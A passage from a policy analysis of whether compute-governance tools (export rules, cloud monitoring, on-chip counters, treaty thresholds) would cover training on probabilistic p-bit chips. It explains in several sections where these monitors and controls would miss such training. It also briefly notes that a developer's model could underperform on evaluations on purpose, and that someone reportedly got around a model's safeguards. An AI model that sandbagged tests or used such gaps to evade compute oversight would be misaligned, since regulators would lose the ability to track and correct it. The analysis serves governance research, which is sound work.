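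This would weaken manufacturing controls only to the extent that p-bits replaced conventional chips, and so far they do only a small part of those chips' work. Extropic's designs for text and colour photographs still leave much of the work to an FPGA or a neural network. A powerful hybrid system might therefore still need advanced processors, which existing rules already cover. The claim about fewer transistors also comes from Extropic, and nobody outside the company can yet test it on a finished Z1.

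The July announcement mainly concerned a letter of intent that Extropic had signed with the US Department of Commerce for up to $75 million from the department's CHIPS Research and Development Office. The planned funding would help bring the first Z1 clusters into operation and test the chips on generative-AI benchmarks. It would also support Z1.5, a new version that Extropic would make at an American foundry.

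The letter is non-binding, and the money depends on a final agreement and on technical milestones, but the letter is evidence that the government knows about this hardware and considers it potentially important for AI. BIS belongs to the same department, so the officials who would decide how to score Z1 could learn about the chip from colleagues. A final agreement could also restrict where Extropic makes or sells its chips, though the announcement mentions no such condition.

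### China's draft export list

China is also extending its controls on technology exports. On 16 October 2026, its commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies to an existing export catalogue. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that 23 of them concern AI. Of the 40, the draft would prohibit exports of 14 and restrict exports of 26, which companies could still export if they met the requirements.

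The prohibitions include the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data and of AI agents that serve defence or critical infrastructure. Global Times also mentions design technology for 2.5- and 3-dimensional AI chips, which place pieces of silicon side by side on a shared base or stack them. The News International's *China proposes tighter AI export controls amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the list also includes computing clusters. The ministry describes the revision as routine and not directed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026).

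These categories describe kinds of technology, so regulators could apply them without converting flips into operations. They would find it harder to decide whether a probabilistic chip is an "AI chip" and whether a group of them is the kind of computing cluster the draft means. A single flat chip like Z1 would not fit the category for 2.5- and 3-dimensional designs, but a version with stacked layers might. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports an exemption for technology already public through papers or open-source releases, so published research, including much of what is known about p-bits, would probably remain free to leave China.

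EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) reports that companies have had to register some transfers in advance since the day the draft was published. If a Chinese laboratory developed a competitive probabilistic chip whose design fell into one of the listed categories, the Chinese government could therefore learn of a transfer abroad before it happened.

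## Whether cloud monitoring and data-centre checks would notice

Most export rules apply when someone sells or ships a machine. A customer who rents computing time over the internet never receives a chip, so a government that wants to know about the training has to rely on the data-centre operator. The operator can report training on p-bits only if it can tell what the customer is doing, and it may have no reason to report anything unless the law requires it.

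### What a provider can observe

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) grades 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI computing by how close they are to practical use. Billing records are among the closest, because cloud companies already log which chips a customer rents, how many, for how long, and how much power and network capacity they use. Know-your-customer checks would add the customer's identity, owners and stated purpose.

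A provider can also infer the type of work without reading the customer's programs. Training a large neural network keeps the chips' arithmetic circuits busy, moves a lot of data, and draws high, steady power for weeks. Ansari reports that classifiers trained on measurements from a computing cluster at MIT recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, although nobody has systematically tested them on customers who disguise their work. Another suggested sign is the share of a chip's executed instructions that are multiply-accumulates.

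Electricity records and infrared images of waste heat can reveal a large data centre from outside the building. But power use alone can't distinguish AI training from climate simulation, and Ansari found no published study of how often this method would raise a false alarm.

### What the law required in December 2026

The main American rule on remote access took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires companies to get a licence to supply advanced chips to an overseas data centre if they know the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The law firm Morrison Foerster gives the threshold for "significant" as a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million, or about 760 of Nvidia's H200 chips. A data centre that starts such a service after buying its chips also needs a licence. The Bureau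 of Industry and Security (BIS) requires data centres and chip exporters to investigate who owns their customers, but exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule's aim as aligning remote access with the existing controls on shipments. The new rule therefore has the same gaps as the chip-export rule. It covers chips under entries 3A090 and 4A090 and a few related entries, so quantum annealers and the FPGA in the digit experiment don't count towards the total. Extropic's Z1 would count only if BIS scored its connections and the chip had non-planar transistors. Even then, the roughly 3,700 chips in the planned cluster would have a combined TPP of about 6.3 million, around half the threshold. The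 rule is also aimed at overseas data centres, so it probably wouldn't apply to a Chinese company using a cluster in the United States.

In January 2024, the Department of Commerce proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and to report any whose rental could result in a large AI model capable of helping with cyberattacks. The reporting duty came from Executive Order 14110, which is no longer in force, and the department appears not to have issued a final rule.

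The draft would have covered some unusual hardware, because it applied to any service that supplied processing or other basic computing resources on which customers could run software of their choice. That includes a rented server with an FPGA, and arguably a p-bit cluster that runs customers' own programs. But identifying customers is only part of the task, and the reporting duty would have depended on technical conditions that Commerce had not yet set. The order's own test for computing clusters required 10²⁰ operations a second and network links above 100 gigabits a second. Extropic's cluster would reach less than 2% of the required operations a second, by the connection count.

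Some existing duties depend on the purpose of the work. Commerce guidance from May 2025 warns that companies may need a licence to supply advanced chips, and Americans may need one to provide support, if they know that the result will be an AI model for a Chinese company with a military-intelligence or weapons-of-mass-destruction use. The restriction on support does not depend on a chip's score, so it could apply to an American engineer who helped such a customer use a p-bit cluster, but only if the engineer knew about the intended use. When the Bureau of Industry and Security eased its policy on selling some chips to China in January 2026, it added a narrower duty for buyers to screen their remote users as a condition of the licence.

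Congress has considered giving BIS broader powers. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, according to CM Trade Law's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) reports that a companion bill was still awaiting a Senate vote at the end of July. The act would let BIS control remote access to any item under its export rules when national security required it. BIS would choose the items, so it could name FPGAs or probabilistic chips without first converting flips into arithmetic operations.

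The Senate version may be less flexible. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the policy institute IAPS, argues that this version defines cloud infrastructure services too narrowly. This could matter for companies like Extropic and D-Wave, whose customers may submit a problem and receive samples instead of renting a complete computer.

The Cloud Security Act, introduced in June 2026, would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). They could do so whatever kind of chip the customer was using. The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to include location verification, but it identifies those chips by their export entries. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported in July that lawmakers were trying to add three chip-export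 measures to the annual defence bill, apparently including the Chip Security Act.

The European AI Act puts its duties on the companies that develop and use AI, and does not require cloud providers to identify customers who train large models. A separate European energy law requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy use. More than a hundred of Extropic's planned clusters would fit below that limit, counting only the chips' power. China has long required many online services to check users' real names, and its cloud companies verify their customers, but these checks don't measure how much training a customer does.

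### Renting FPGAs

Several cloud companies rent out FPGAs. Microsoft, for example, has offered the Alveo U250, the card used in the digit experiment. The provider knows who is paying, which cards they are renting and for how long. But customers also use FPGAs for genetics, finance and video processing, so the provider can infer little from a rental about whether the customer is training a model.

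Before customers can load a circuit design, it must pass Microsoft's automatic check for circuits that could damage the hardware or interfere with other users. An engineer who examined a design closely might recognise thousands of identical p-bits, but the check isn't meant to find them.

A classifier that recognises training on GPUs would probably miss the digit run, because the FPGA was sampling for only about 2% of the time. An FPGA also has no instruction stream in which to count multiply-accumulates, because its circuit determines each step. Most of the data moved between the processor and the FPGA. In a cloud server, that transfer would happen inside the rented machine, which network monitoring does not cover.

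Rental time gives a more useful upper limit. Researchers have proposed that providers add up each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings as the total approaches a regulatory threshold. At the U250's claimed peak speed, the 20-hour digit run would count as 2.4×10¹⁸ operations, about 800 times its connection count, so this method would greatly overestimate the sampling rather than miss it. Even at that speed, a thousand cards would need more than nine years to reach the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations, so a provider would be right not to issue a warning about the digit run.

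### Renting annealer time

D-Wave's customers send weights and biases over the internet and receive patterns back. D-Wave needs the weights to set up the machine, so it can see much more of the work than a provider that rents out a whole computer.

Those weights could also reveal training. A customer training a Boltzmann machine sends them repeatedly with small corrections each time, whereas the weights in an optimisation problem usually stay fixed. D-Wave could look for that pattern, although some optimisation methods also adjust a problem between attempts.

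The provider could learn almost nothing about the workload from power use, because an annealer's refrigerator uses most of the power and has to run constantly, whatever problem the chip is solving. The conventional computer that updates the weights may belong to the customer, in which case D-Wave would not see those calculations either.

### Renting a p-bit cluster

Extropic lets some users run experiments remotely on a group of its small XTR-0 systems. It also offers early access to an online service that runs probabilistic programs, but GPUs currently simulate the p-bits. A model trained through that service would use ordinary chips, so the usual signals would apply. The company plans to offer its first Z1 clusters through the same service.

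The standard signals would be less informative on a Z1 cluster. The provider could see the number of chips and hours from the account, but couldn't multiply them by a peak speed in FLOP per second, because Z1 has none. A classifier trained on neural networks would have no examples of this kind of training in its data. The p-bits also flip in the same way whether they are solving a puzzle or training a model.

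The clearest difference would again be in the weights. Training would require the host computers to send the cluster a full new set at every update. Assuming 4 bits per weight, each set would take up about 4 gigabytes, compared with 236 gigabytes for a single set of 16-bit corrections for a language model with 118 billion weights. The traffic would therefore be modest by the standards of AI training, but the operator could easily recognise the repeated transfers.

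The cluster would differ most from a GPU data centre in its power use. According to Ansari, training BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts. Extropic's chips would draw less than 4 kilowatts in total. No one could pick out a load that small from a city's electricity records or an infrared image.

However, the chips would need servers, which also draw power. If we assume that each server holds eight of the cluster's roughly 230 cards and draws 500 watts for everything else, the 29 servers would add more than 14 kilowatts, over three times as much as the chips. A hybrid model of the kind Extropic expects could also need GPUs, and providers already know how to measure their power use and arithmetic. If GPUs did more of the training, the p-bits' low power use would conceal less of it.

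### Few machines, but no duty to report

Low power use would matter more if regulators had to search for unknown machines. Extropic has announced the cluster, is negotiating with the Department of Commerce for funding, and would control access to it. D-Wave is similarly well known. A government could start by asking a few companies who is using these machines, whereas GPUs are spread across thousands of data centres.

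A provider of this kind could see most of what a regulator would want to know, including the customer's identity, how much machine time the customer used and, if it looked, whether the weights kept changing. But no American or European rule in force in December 2026 would clearly require it to report a customer just for training a large model on p-bits.

This advantage depends on the machines staying rare and on customers renting them, but Extropic also plans to sell workstation cards and small sticks with two Z1 chips each. Cloud monitoring covers only rented machines, so it would miss hardware that customers kept in their own buildings, as it does with GPUs. A stick would hold about half a million p-bits, more than a hundred times as many as the digit network but only about 0.05% of the planned cluster's total.

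### Checks built into chips

Monitoring built into a chip could also cover machines that no cloud company controls. Nvidia's H100 already contains counters for floating-point operations, memory use and traffic between chips. Ansari describes proposals to adapt them so that a regulator could check how much training a developer had done. On Z1, a FLOP counter would stay at zero no matter how long the chip sampled. A flip counter like the one on the Santa Barbara FPGA could measure how much sampling a commercial chip had done. A regulator would still have to convert that count before comparing it with a training threshold.

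Another proposal is to scatter small security circuits across the chip, each of which stops working unless it regularly receives a signed licence. In the version Ansari describes, a chip could have 10,000 of these circuits, each with up to 40,000 transistors. Together they would use up to 400 million transistors, about 0.5% of those in an H100. The foundry rule's method gives Z1 at most about 4.3 billion transistors, so 400 million would be at least 9% of its total. Such a small chip might need fewer circuits. The licence could also limit running time instead of operations, which would avoid having to count flips.

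Thermal noise causes a different problem for checks that repeat part of the training. In proof-of-learning, the developer saves the weights at intervals and records which data came next. An inspector can then rerun a short stretch and see whether it leads to nearly the same weights. The digit experiment's FPGA used pseudorandom generators, which produce the same sequence from the same starting values, so an inspector could repeat its samples exactly. Nobody can repeat the electrical noise in Z1, so an inspector could only check whether the recorded weights were statistically plausible. That would be weaker evidence because the test would have to allow for so much variation.

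Location checks have no such difficulty. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Several servers can narrow down the location. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. A probabilistic chip could take part if it or an attached controller could store a key and sign messages. The Chip Security Act would require location checks for such a chip only if it fell under one of the listed export entries.

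Most of the other mechanisms are years away, even for GPUs. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them and another four years for them to become widespread. Ansari acknowledges that the paper does not systematically address neuromorphic, quantum or optical hardware, and it doesn't mention p-bits. Its ratings for counters and workload classifiers are therefore weak evidence of how well those tools would work on probabilistic hardware.

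### Which chips a treaty would cover

An international agreement to limit AI training would need its own definition of the hardware it covers. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose fitting AI chips with an extra processor that could prove how a chip had been used or block prohibited uses. They would leave it to an international body to decide which chips are relevant to AI, and they expect members to keep renegotiating the thresholds.

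They offer 3A090 as evidence that a workable definition is possible. After BIS revised the entry in 2023, Chinese buyers turned from legal alternatives to smuggling, which suggests that the new definition covered the chips they wanted. This is good evidence for GPUs, but it doesn't show that the same scores would work for probabilistic chips, because no competitive one was available to buy.

Aarne and Petrie also answer the objection that better algorithms will make any fixed amount of compute more powerful, arguing that the same improvements help whoever has the most compute, so a treaty could still focus on the largest clusters. A breakthrough in p-bit training would fit this argument less well, because it would help the owners of probabilistic chips, who might not be the companies with the largest GPU clusters.

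Under the proposal, the international body would keep registers of data centres, chip factories and chipmaking equipment, and inspectors would check that factories weren't making unregistered AI chips. Ansari notes that fewer than two dozen factories could make chips below 14 nanometres in 2023. If Extropic is right that factories using older processes can make its chips, inspectors would have many more places to visit. However, Aarne and Petrie suggest a fairly low threshold for registering data-centre chips, because registration is cheap and makes it easier to add stricter oversight later. A low threshold could bring in probabilistic chips early if the body had agreed how to score them.

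Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a much stricter treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They define AI chips mainly as specialised chips designed for AI, but their definition leaves room for other hardware that people could adapt to AI. Z1 would fit that definition, and an FPGA might. But the treaty measures cluster size in H100-equivalents, using the same TPP formula as the American export rule, and requires monitoring only for clusters above 16.

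That limit corresponds to a TPP of about 253,000, roughly a fiftieth of the threshold in the American rule on remote access. If inspectors counted Z1's connections, about 150 chips, which would fit on ten cards, would reach the limit, and the planned cluster would reach 25 times the limit. No number of Z1 chips would reach it if inspectors counted only digital arithmetic.

The draft could also restrict new hardware before anyone has to score it, because it would prohibit research into more efficient AI chips and into forms of AI beyond machine learning. The ban on chip research could apply to much of Extropic's work, and perhaps to university projects on p-bits for AI.

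## Ways to widen the rules and what they cost

Lawmakers could respond to probabilistic hardware in at least seven ways, which this section compares using two machines. One is the university FPGA that learned handwritten digits in 20 hours. The other is a hypothetical cluster of a billion p-bits, like the one Extropic plans, that samples for a year and trains a general-purpose model as capable as the leading ones. If each p-bit updated 50 million times a second, the cluster would make about 1.6×10²⁴ flips in that year.

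The digit machine poses no risk that would justify a legal duty, so any sensible version of the seven options would leave it out. The cluster is harder to write a rule for, because a rule broad enough to cover it may also cover people who draw samples for other reasons. For example, physicists study magnets and materials by random sampling (Monte Carlo simulation), and logistics companies could use p-bits to plan delivery routes.

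| Option | Would it cover the year-long cluster run? | What it might cover by mistake | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count operations of any kind | unclear for analogue chips | little, if it applies only to training AI models | developer's own count |
| Publish conversion rates | depends on the rate | weak p-bit models, if the rate is too high | flips times an official factor |
| Use training cost or energy | probably not | ordinary computing, if the limit is low | accounts, electricity meters |
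| Test capabilities | yes, but late | few models | benchmarks and expert testing |
| Regulate large developers | only if a big spender trains the model | harmless projects at large companies | company accounts |
| List probabilistic chips | yes, when someone sells the chips | physics and logistics customers | chip specifications |
| Keep the rules and review them | not until a review changes them | nothing new | published results, sales |

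### Critiques of compute thresholds

Compute is a contested measure of risk even on ordinary chips. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Better data and training methods let small models overtake large ones. On one public leaderboard, the best daily scores of models with up to 13 billion weights rose from an average of about 39% to 77% in two years. Hooker adds that a new architecture could make any existing threshold irrelevant, and that nobody has justified setting the threshold at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ rather than some other number.

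Hooker does credit FLOP with one advantage, that the count stays the same whatever hardware a developer uses. In 2012, Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats, and a year later another team solved the same task with two cores and four GPUs. A limit on the number of processors would have failed, but a FLOP count could still have worked, since GPUs do the same kind of arithmetic faster. FLOP counts lose even this advantage when the hardware uses p-bits.

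Heim and Leonie Koessler replied to Hooker later in 2024. They see a compute threshold as a first filter that picks out models for closer examination, not as a way to decide what precautions a developer must take. They consider compute the best available measure for this filter, partly because developers can estimate it before training starts. Leading developers have kept multiplying their training compute since then, which supports this view for conventional chips. But Heim and Koessler expect the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually, and a sudden success with p-bits would weaken it abruptly.

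In the policy literature, the closest parallel to p-bits is neuromorphic chips, which imitate the brain by computing with brief pulses called spikes. Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal (2026), in *Governance at the Edge of Architecture*, call compute thresholds "inapplicable" to these chips because the chips work only when a spike arrives and have no fixed equivalent in FLOP. Their main evidence is IBM's NorthPole chip, which ran a 3-billion-weight language model and produced about 73 times as many tokens per unit of energy as an Nvidia H100.

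The general argument is sound, but NorthPole is a poor example of it. The chip was running a finished model, and a threshold would have counted that model's training in the usual way. Its 4-bit integer operations also count under California's law. The comparison with the H100 favors NorthPole, because the H100 handled one stream of text at a time while NorthPole handled 28. The example shows that FLOP is a bad measure of efficiency, not that a powerful model could escape a training threshold.

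### Counting all operations, or converting them

The simplest change, which Heim recommended, is to write "operations" without naming a type. Recent American proposals have not done this. Maldonado reports in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that Illinois and a draft federal bill both follow California's "integer or floating-point" wording. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint for federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, is even narrower. It refers only to floating-point operations, so it would leave out the FPGA's fixed-point sums.

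Heim's wording would cover digital p-bits with almost no downside. Monte Carlo physics simulations and route planning would stay outside a training threshold, since neither trains a general-purpose model. The same wording in a rule about computing clusters would cover both uses.

A rule that counts "any operation" still needs to define an operation. In the fast GPU program by Bisson and colleagues, each instruction acts on 64 units at once. A flip therefore takes less than half an operation if a regulator counts instructions, but up to 30 if the regulator counts operations on each bit. An analogue chip executes no instructions, so the regulator would need a conversion rate to express its work in operations.

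A government could publish such a rate for each kind of hardware. The difficulty is choosing it, as these original estimates for the year-long run show:

| Operations per flip | Where the rate comes from | Total for the year | Above 10²⁵ (EU)? | Above 10²⁶ (US states)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 1 | GPU arithmetic for clothing pictures of similar quality | 1.6×10²⁴ | no | no |
| 32 | connections to 16 neighbours | 5×10²⁵ | yes | no |
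| about 80 | operations a GPU would execute to simulate the flip | 1.3×10²⁶ | yes | yes |
| about 1,800 | GPU time on an irregular network, at peak speed | 2.8×10²⁷ | yes | yes |

The first and last rates both compare p-bits with GPUs on a real task, but they differ by a factor of 1,800 because the tasks differ. The relevant rate would be the one for training language models, which nobody can measure until p-bits have trained a reasonable language model.

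The choice of counting method would matter even sooner under a treaty. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposed agreements. Four set thresholds, and two of those would start to regulate a cluster at 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ operations a second. The billion-p-bit cluster would exceed both levels by the connection count, but neither at one operation per flip.

Export officials have used conversion formulas for decades, and have had to keep changing them. Hawkins and Vuduc (2025), in *Back to Bits*, trace the American ones from a 1991 score that adjusted for bit length, through a 2006 score that favoured 64-bit arithmetic, to the current TPP. They propose replacing all of these with a unit from information theory. It measures how much a computation's output depends on its input:

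I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output, in bits, and H(Y|X) is the uncertainty that remains once the input is known. A p-bit with an input of 0 outputs a random value, so it scores zero. If its input is +1 half the time and −1 the other half, its output has the same sign as its input in 88% of updates, and it scores 0.47 bits. A p-bit can score at most one bit per flip, so the whole cluster would process at most 5×10¹⁶ bits a second. That is about as much as three Nvidia H200s if each GPU multiplication counts as 16 bits, whereas counting connections made the cluster equivalent to 1,600 GPUs.

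This result applies the unit beyond deterministic digital computing, to which Hawkins and Vuduc limit their method for now. It also depends on how operations are divided, because the calculation counts a p-bit's whole sum over 16 neighbours as one operation but counts each multiply-accumulate on the GPU separately. The unit also penalises noise, which a sampler needs to work.

A government could also drop the common unit and track each type of accelerator by its own limits. This already makes sense for conventional chips. Memory bandwidth is a good guide to a GPU's speed, but analysts usually measure it for a kind of external memory that Groq's LPU, a chip for running language models, doesn't have. For p-bit machines, it could track flips per second, neighbours per p-bit, the speed of links between chips, the time it takes to load weights, and mixing times on standard networks. These figures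 wouldn't trigger a legal duty by themselves, but they would show what was holding the hardware back and whether someone had fixed it.

### Training cost and energy

A cost threshold can apply to any machine. California's unsuccessful 2024 bill, SB 1047, combined a threshold of 10²⁶ operations with a compute cost of at least $100 million (Ball and Ramakrishnan, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, 2025). ARI proposes the same two figures, but counts everything a developer spent on training models in the past year. SB 1047 and ARI's proposal each cover a developer only if it meets both conditions, so the cost test can't bring in developers who fall below the compute threshold. It would help with p-bits only if meeting either condition were enough. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) comes closer to this by recommending independent thresholds for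 cost and compute.

Even a separate threshold of $100 million might not cover the cluster. Extropic has not published a price, but its planned federal funding of up to $75 million would support both a new chip and the first clusters. A year's electricity for the chips and their servers would cost about $16,000 at ten cents a kilowatt-hour. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out that costs are also hard to compare between companies. One developer may rent hardware at market prices while another builds its own.

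A trigger based on energy use would work even less well, since saving energy is the main reason to build this hardware. By the connection count, the cluster would reach 10²⁵ operations in 72 days and use about 31 megawatt-hours, including its servers. GPUs would need nearly 2,000 megawatt-hours for the same number of operations. If a regulator lowered the limit to 31 megawatt-hours, the rule would also cover anyone who ran 26 H100s for 72 days. The regulator would then have to investigate many university groups running physics simulations to find one p-bit cluster.

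Kashif and colleagues suggest instead that manufacturers publish the energy a chip needs to produce one output on a standard test. Intel's Loihi 2 uses about 0.0025 millijoules to classify a handwritten digit, compared with 10 to 30 millijoules for a GPU of similar accuracy. Publishing these figures would help regulators identify efficient hardware. But the two chips recognise the same digits about equally well despite the difference in energy, so the figure doesn't indicate how capable or dangerous a model is.

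### Tested capabilities

Testing the finished model avoids the problem of units. Maldonado wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. ARI would start with compute and move to a capability-based definition later. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks.

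The US government has already acted once on what AI models can do. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes a letter that required Anthropic to get a licence before transferring its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person. Reports suggest someone found a way around the models' safeguards, which exposed strong hacking abilities. The letter named the models, so it applied whatever hardware had trained them.

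The cluster's model would meet all of these definitions, the digit network would meet none, and a route planner has no general capabilities to test. The main error would be missing a specialised model that is dangerous in one field but does badly on general benchmarks.

Timing is a bigger problem, because nobody can test a model before it exists. Heim and Koessler add that small changes in a question's wording can alter the results, and that a company could choose easy tests or have its model underperform on purpose. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that developers would have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding one brought them under the law.

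Capability tests could still help set the other thresholds. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends using them to recalibrate compute limits over time. For p-bits, testers could measure how many flips it takes to reach a given level of ability and derive a conversion rate. A mistake in the rate would do less harm in Europe than in California, because a European developer can rebut the presumption of systemic risk by showing that its model is weaker than the most advanced ones.

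### Duties on large developers

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies instead of models. Their sample law applies to any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. They argue that frontier AI companies change more slowly than their models, and that some risks, such as poor security or a disloyal employee, don't come from any single model.

If OpenAI or Google trained a model on the cluster, this law would cover it regardless of how flips were counted. The sample text refers to "deep neural networks or comparable machine learning architectures", which should include a deep Boltzmann network. Regulators could check spending in company accounts. The law would not cover university laboratories or logistics companies unless they also spent a billion dollars on general-purpose AI.

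This option would miss a start-up that used very efficient hardware to train a leading model for $50 million, because it would fall far below the limit. Probabilistic hardware is meant to make training cheap, so the option works well if existing AI companies adopt p-bits but badly if p-bits let a newcomer overtake them.

### Listing probabilistic chips

An export rule could name probabilistic hardware and set limits in p-bits, as the quantum entries do with qubits. It might cover any chip, analogue or digital, with more than 100,000 programmable p-bits that can influence one another. That would exclude the digit machine, which has 4,264, and include Extropic's Z1, which has about 270,000. Officials could read the numbers from a specification sheet. Kashif and colleagues propose something similar for AI hardware in general, sorting systems by features such as whether their weights stay fixed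 or keep changing.

Of the options, this one would most often require licences from people who aren't training generative models. Most p-bit machines so far have solved optimisation problems or simulated physical systems, and nearly all the customers who needed a licence would be buying them for those uses. An exemption for those uses would be hard to enforce, because the same chip can also train generative models.

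Changes in the weights could help tell the uses apart, as they could for a cloud provider, and Kashif and colleagues suggest that chips report the share of weights that changed over a given period. On p-bit hardware, that period would have to be long, because most corrections in the digit run were too small to change a 10-bit weight. The weights might look almost identical after two successive updates even though the network was learning.

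### Keeping the present rules under review

Reviews of compute thresholds already have wide support. ARI wants a federal regulator to revisit its threshold on a fixed cycle, and Heim and Koessler would have officials check American thresholds at least every couple of months. These proposals mostly concern how high the threshold should be. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, which is a good reason to reconsider that figure, but raising or lowering it would not bring a machine with a FLOP count of zero under the rules.

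Hooker instead proposes that regulators examine the top 5% to 10% of models each year, ranked by an index of several measures, so that the threshold would adjust automatically. A capable model trained on p-bits could rank highly even with no FLOP, if the index gave enough weight to test results. However, the index would need agreed weights, and a fixed percentage would cover some models every year whether or not they were dangerous.

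The clearest sign for a review of new hardware to look for would be a language model that was trained partly on p-bits, not just run on them, and that matched a conventional model at lower cost. An earlier sign might be evidence that p-bit models keep improving over several increases in size without a steep rise in mixing time. Large orders for the chips from a leading AI developer would also be a sign, since such a company would probably have tested them first.

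### Acting now or waiting

The case for waiting is strong. No probabilistic machine has trained a model near the frontier. The best-documented one misclassifies one digit in ten, and the best language model designed for p-bits predicts text worse than a small model from 2019. Extropic's cluster is due in 2027 at the earliest. Even if every connection counts, OpenAI would need about 60 such clusters to match the GPUs it used for GPT-6 Astra.

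New hardware usually takes a long time to become important. By Hooker's account, researchers were adapting GPUs to neural networks in the 2000s, but the results that changed the field came in 2011 and 2012, even though GPUs were already a mass-market product. P-bits have no such market. Magnetic p-bits are still limited to small test chips, seven years after engineers projected machines with millions of them.

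Acting early also has drawbacks. Any conversion rate officials chose today could be wrong by a factor of a thousand, and early numbers tend to persist. Hooker suggests that the American figure of 10²⁶ probably influenced the European debate, although neither government had explained its choice. Licensing would burden small companies and university groups, and the officials who ran it would have less time for the GPU-trained models that pose risks now.

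However, rules also take years to take effect. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and could not enforce the Act's duties on general-purpose models until August 2026. American export officials can move much faster, but they took about 13 months to respond to Nvidia's A800 and H800 chips.

AI may also shorten the time needed to develop new hardware. Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, said in 2026 that moving the company's library of basic circuits to a new manufacturing process used to take eight people about ten months, and that an AI tool now does it overnight on one GPU. Google's Jeff Dean expects AI to cut the design of a whole chip from about 18 months to weeks. Factories would still need months to make and package the chips. But if older factories can make p-bits, as Extropic says, manufacturing capacity would delay them less than it delays the newest GPUs.

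Progress in algorithms could be more sudden. Large Boltzmann networks are hard to train mainly because they mix slowly, and a better algorithm could speed up mixing without new hardware. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer using a regulated model to discover a much more efficient architecture, then training a successor that falls below the compute threshold. A training method that made p-bits competitive would be a similar discovery.

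Such a method would probably appear first in GPU simulations, where Extropic already tests its designs, so outsiders might read about it before anyone had built a large machine, unless the developer kept it secret. ARI would require large developers to report confidentially every quarter on how far AI has automated their research, and to report important changes within four business days. A regulator could add a question about new kinds of training hardware to those reports without first deciding how many operations a flip counts as.
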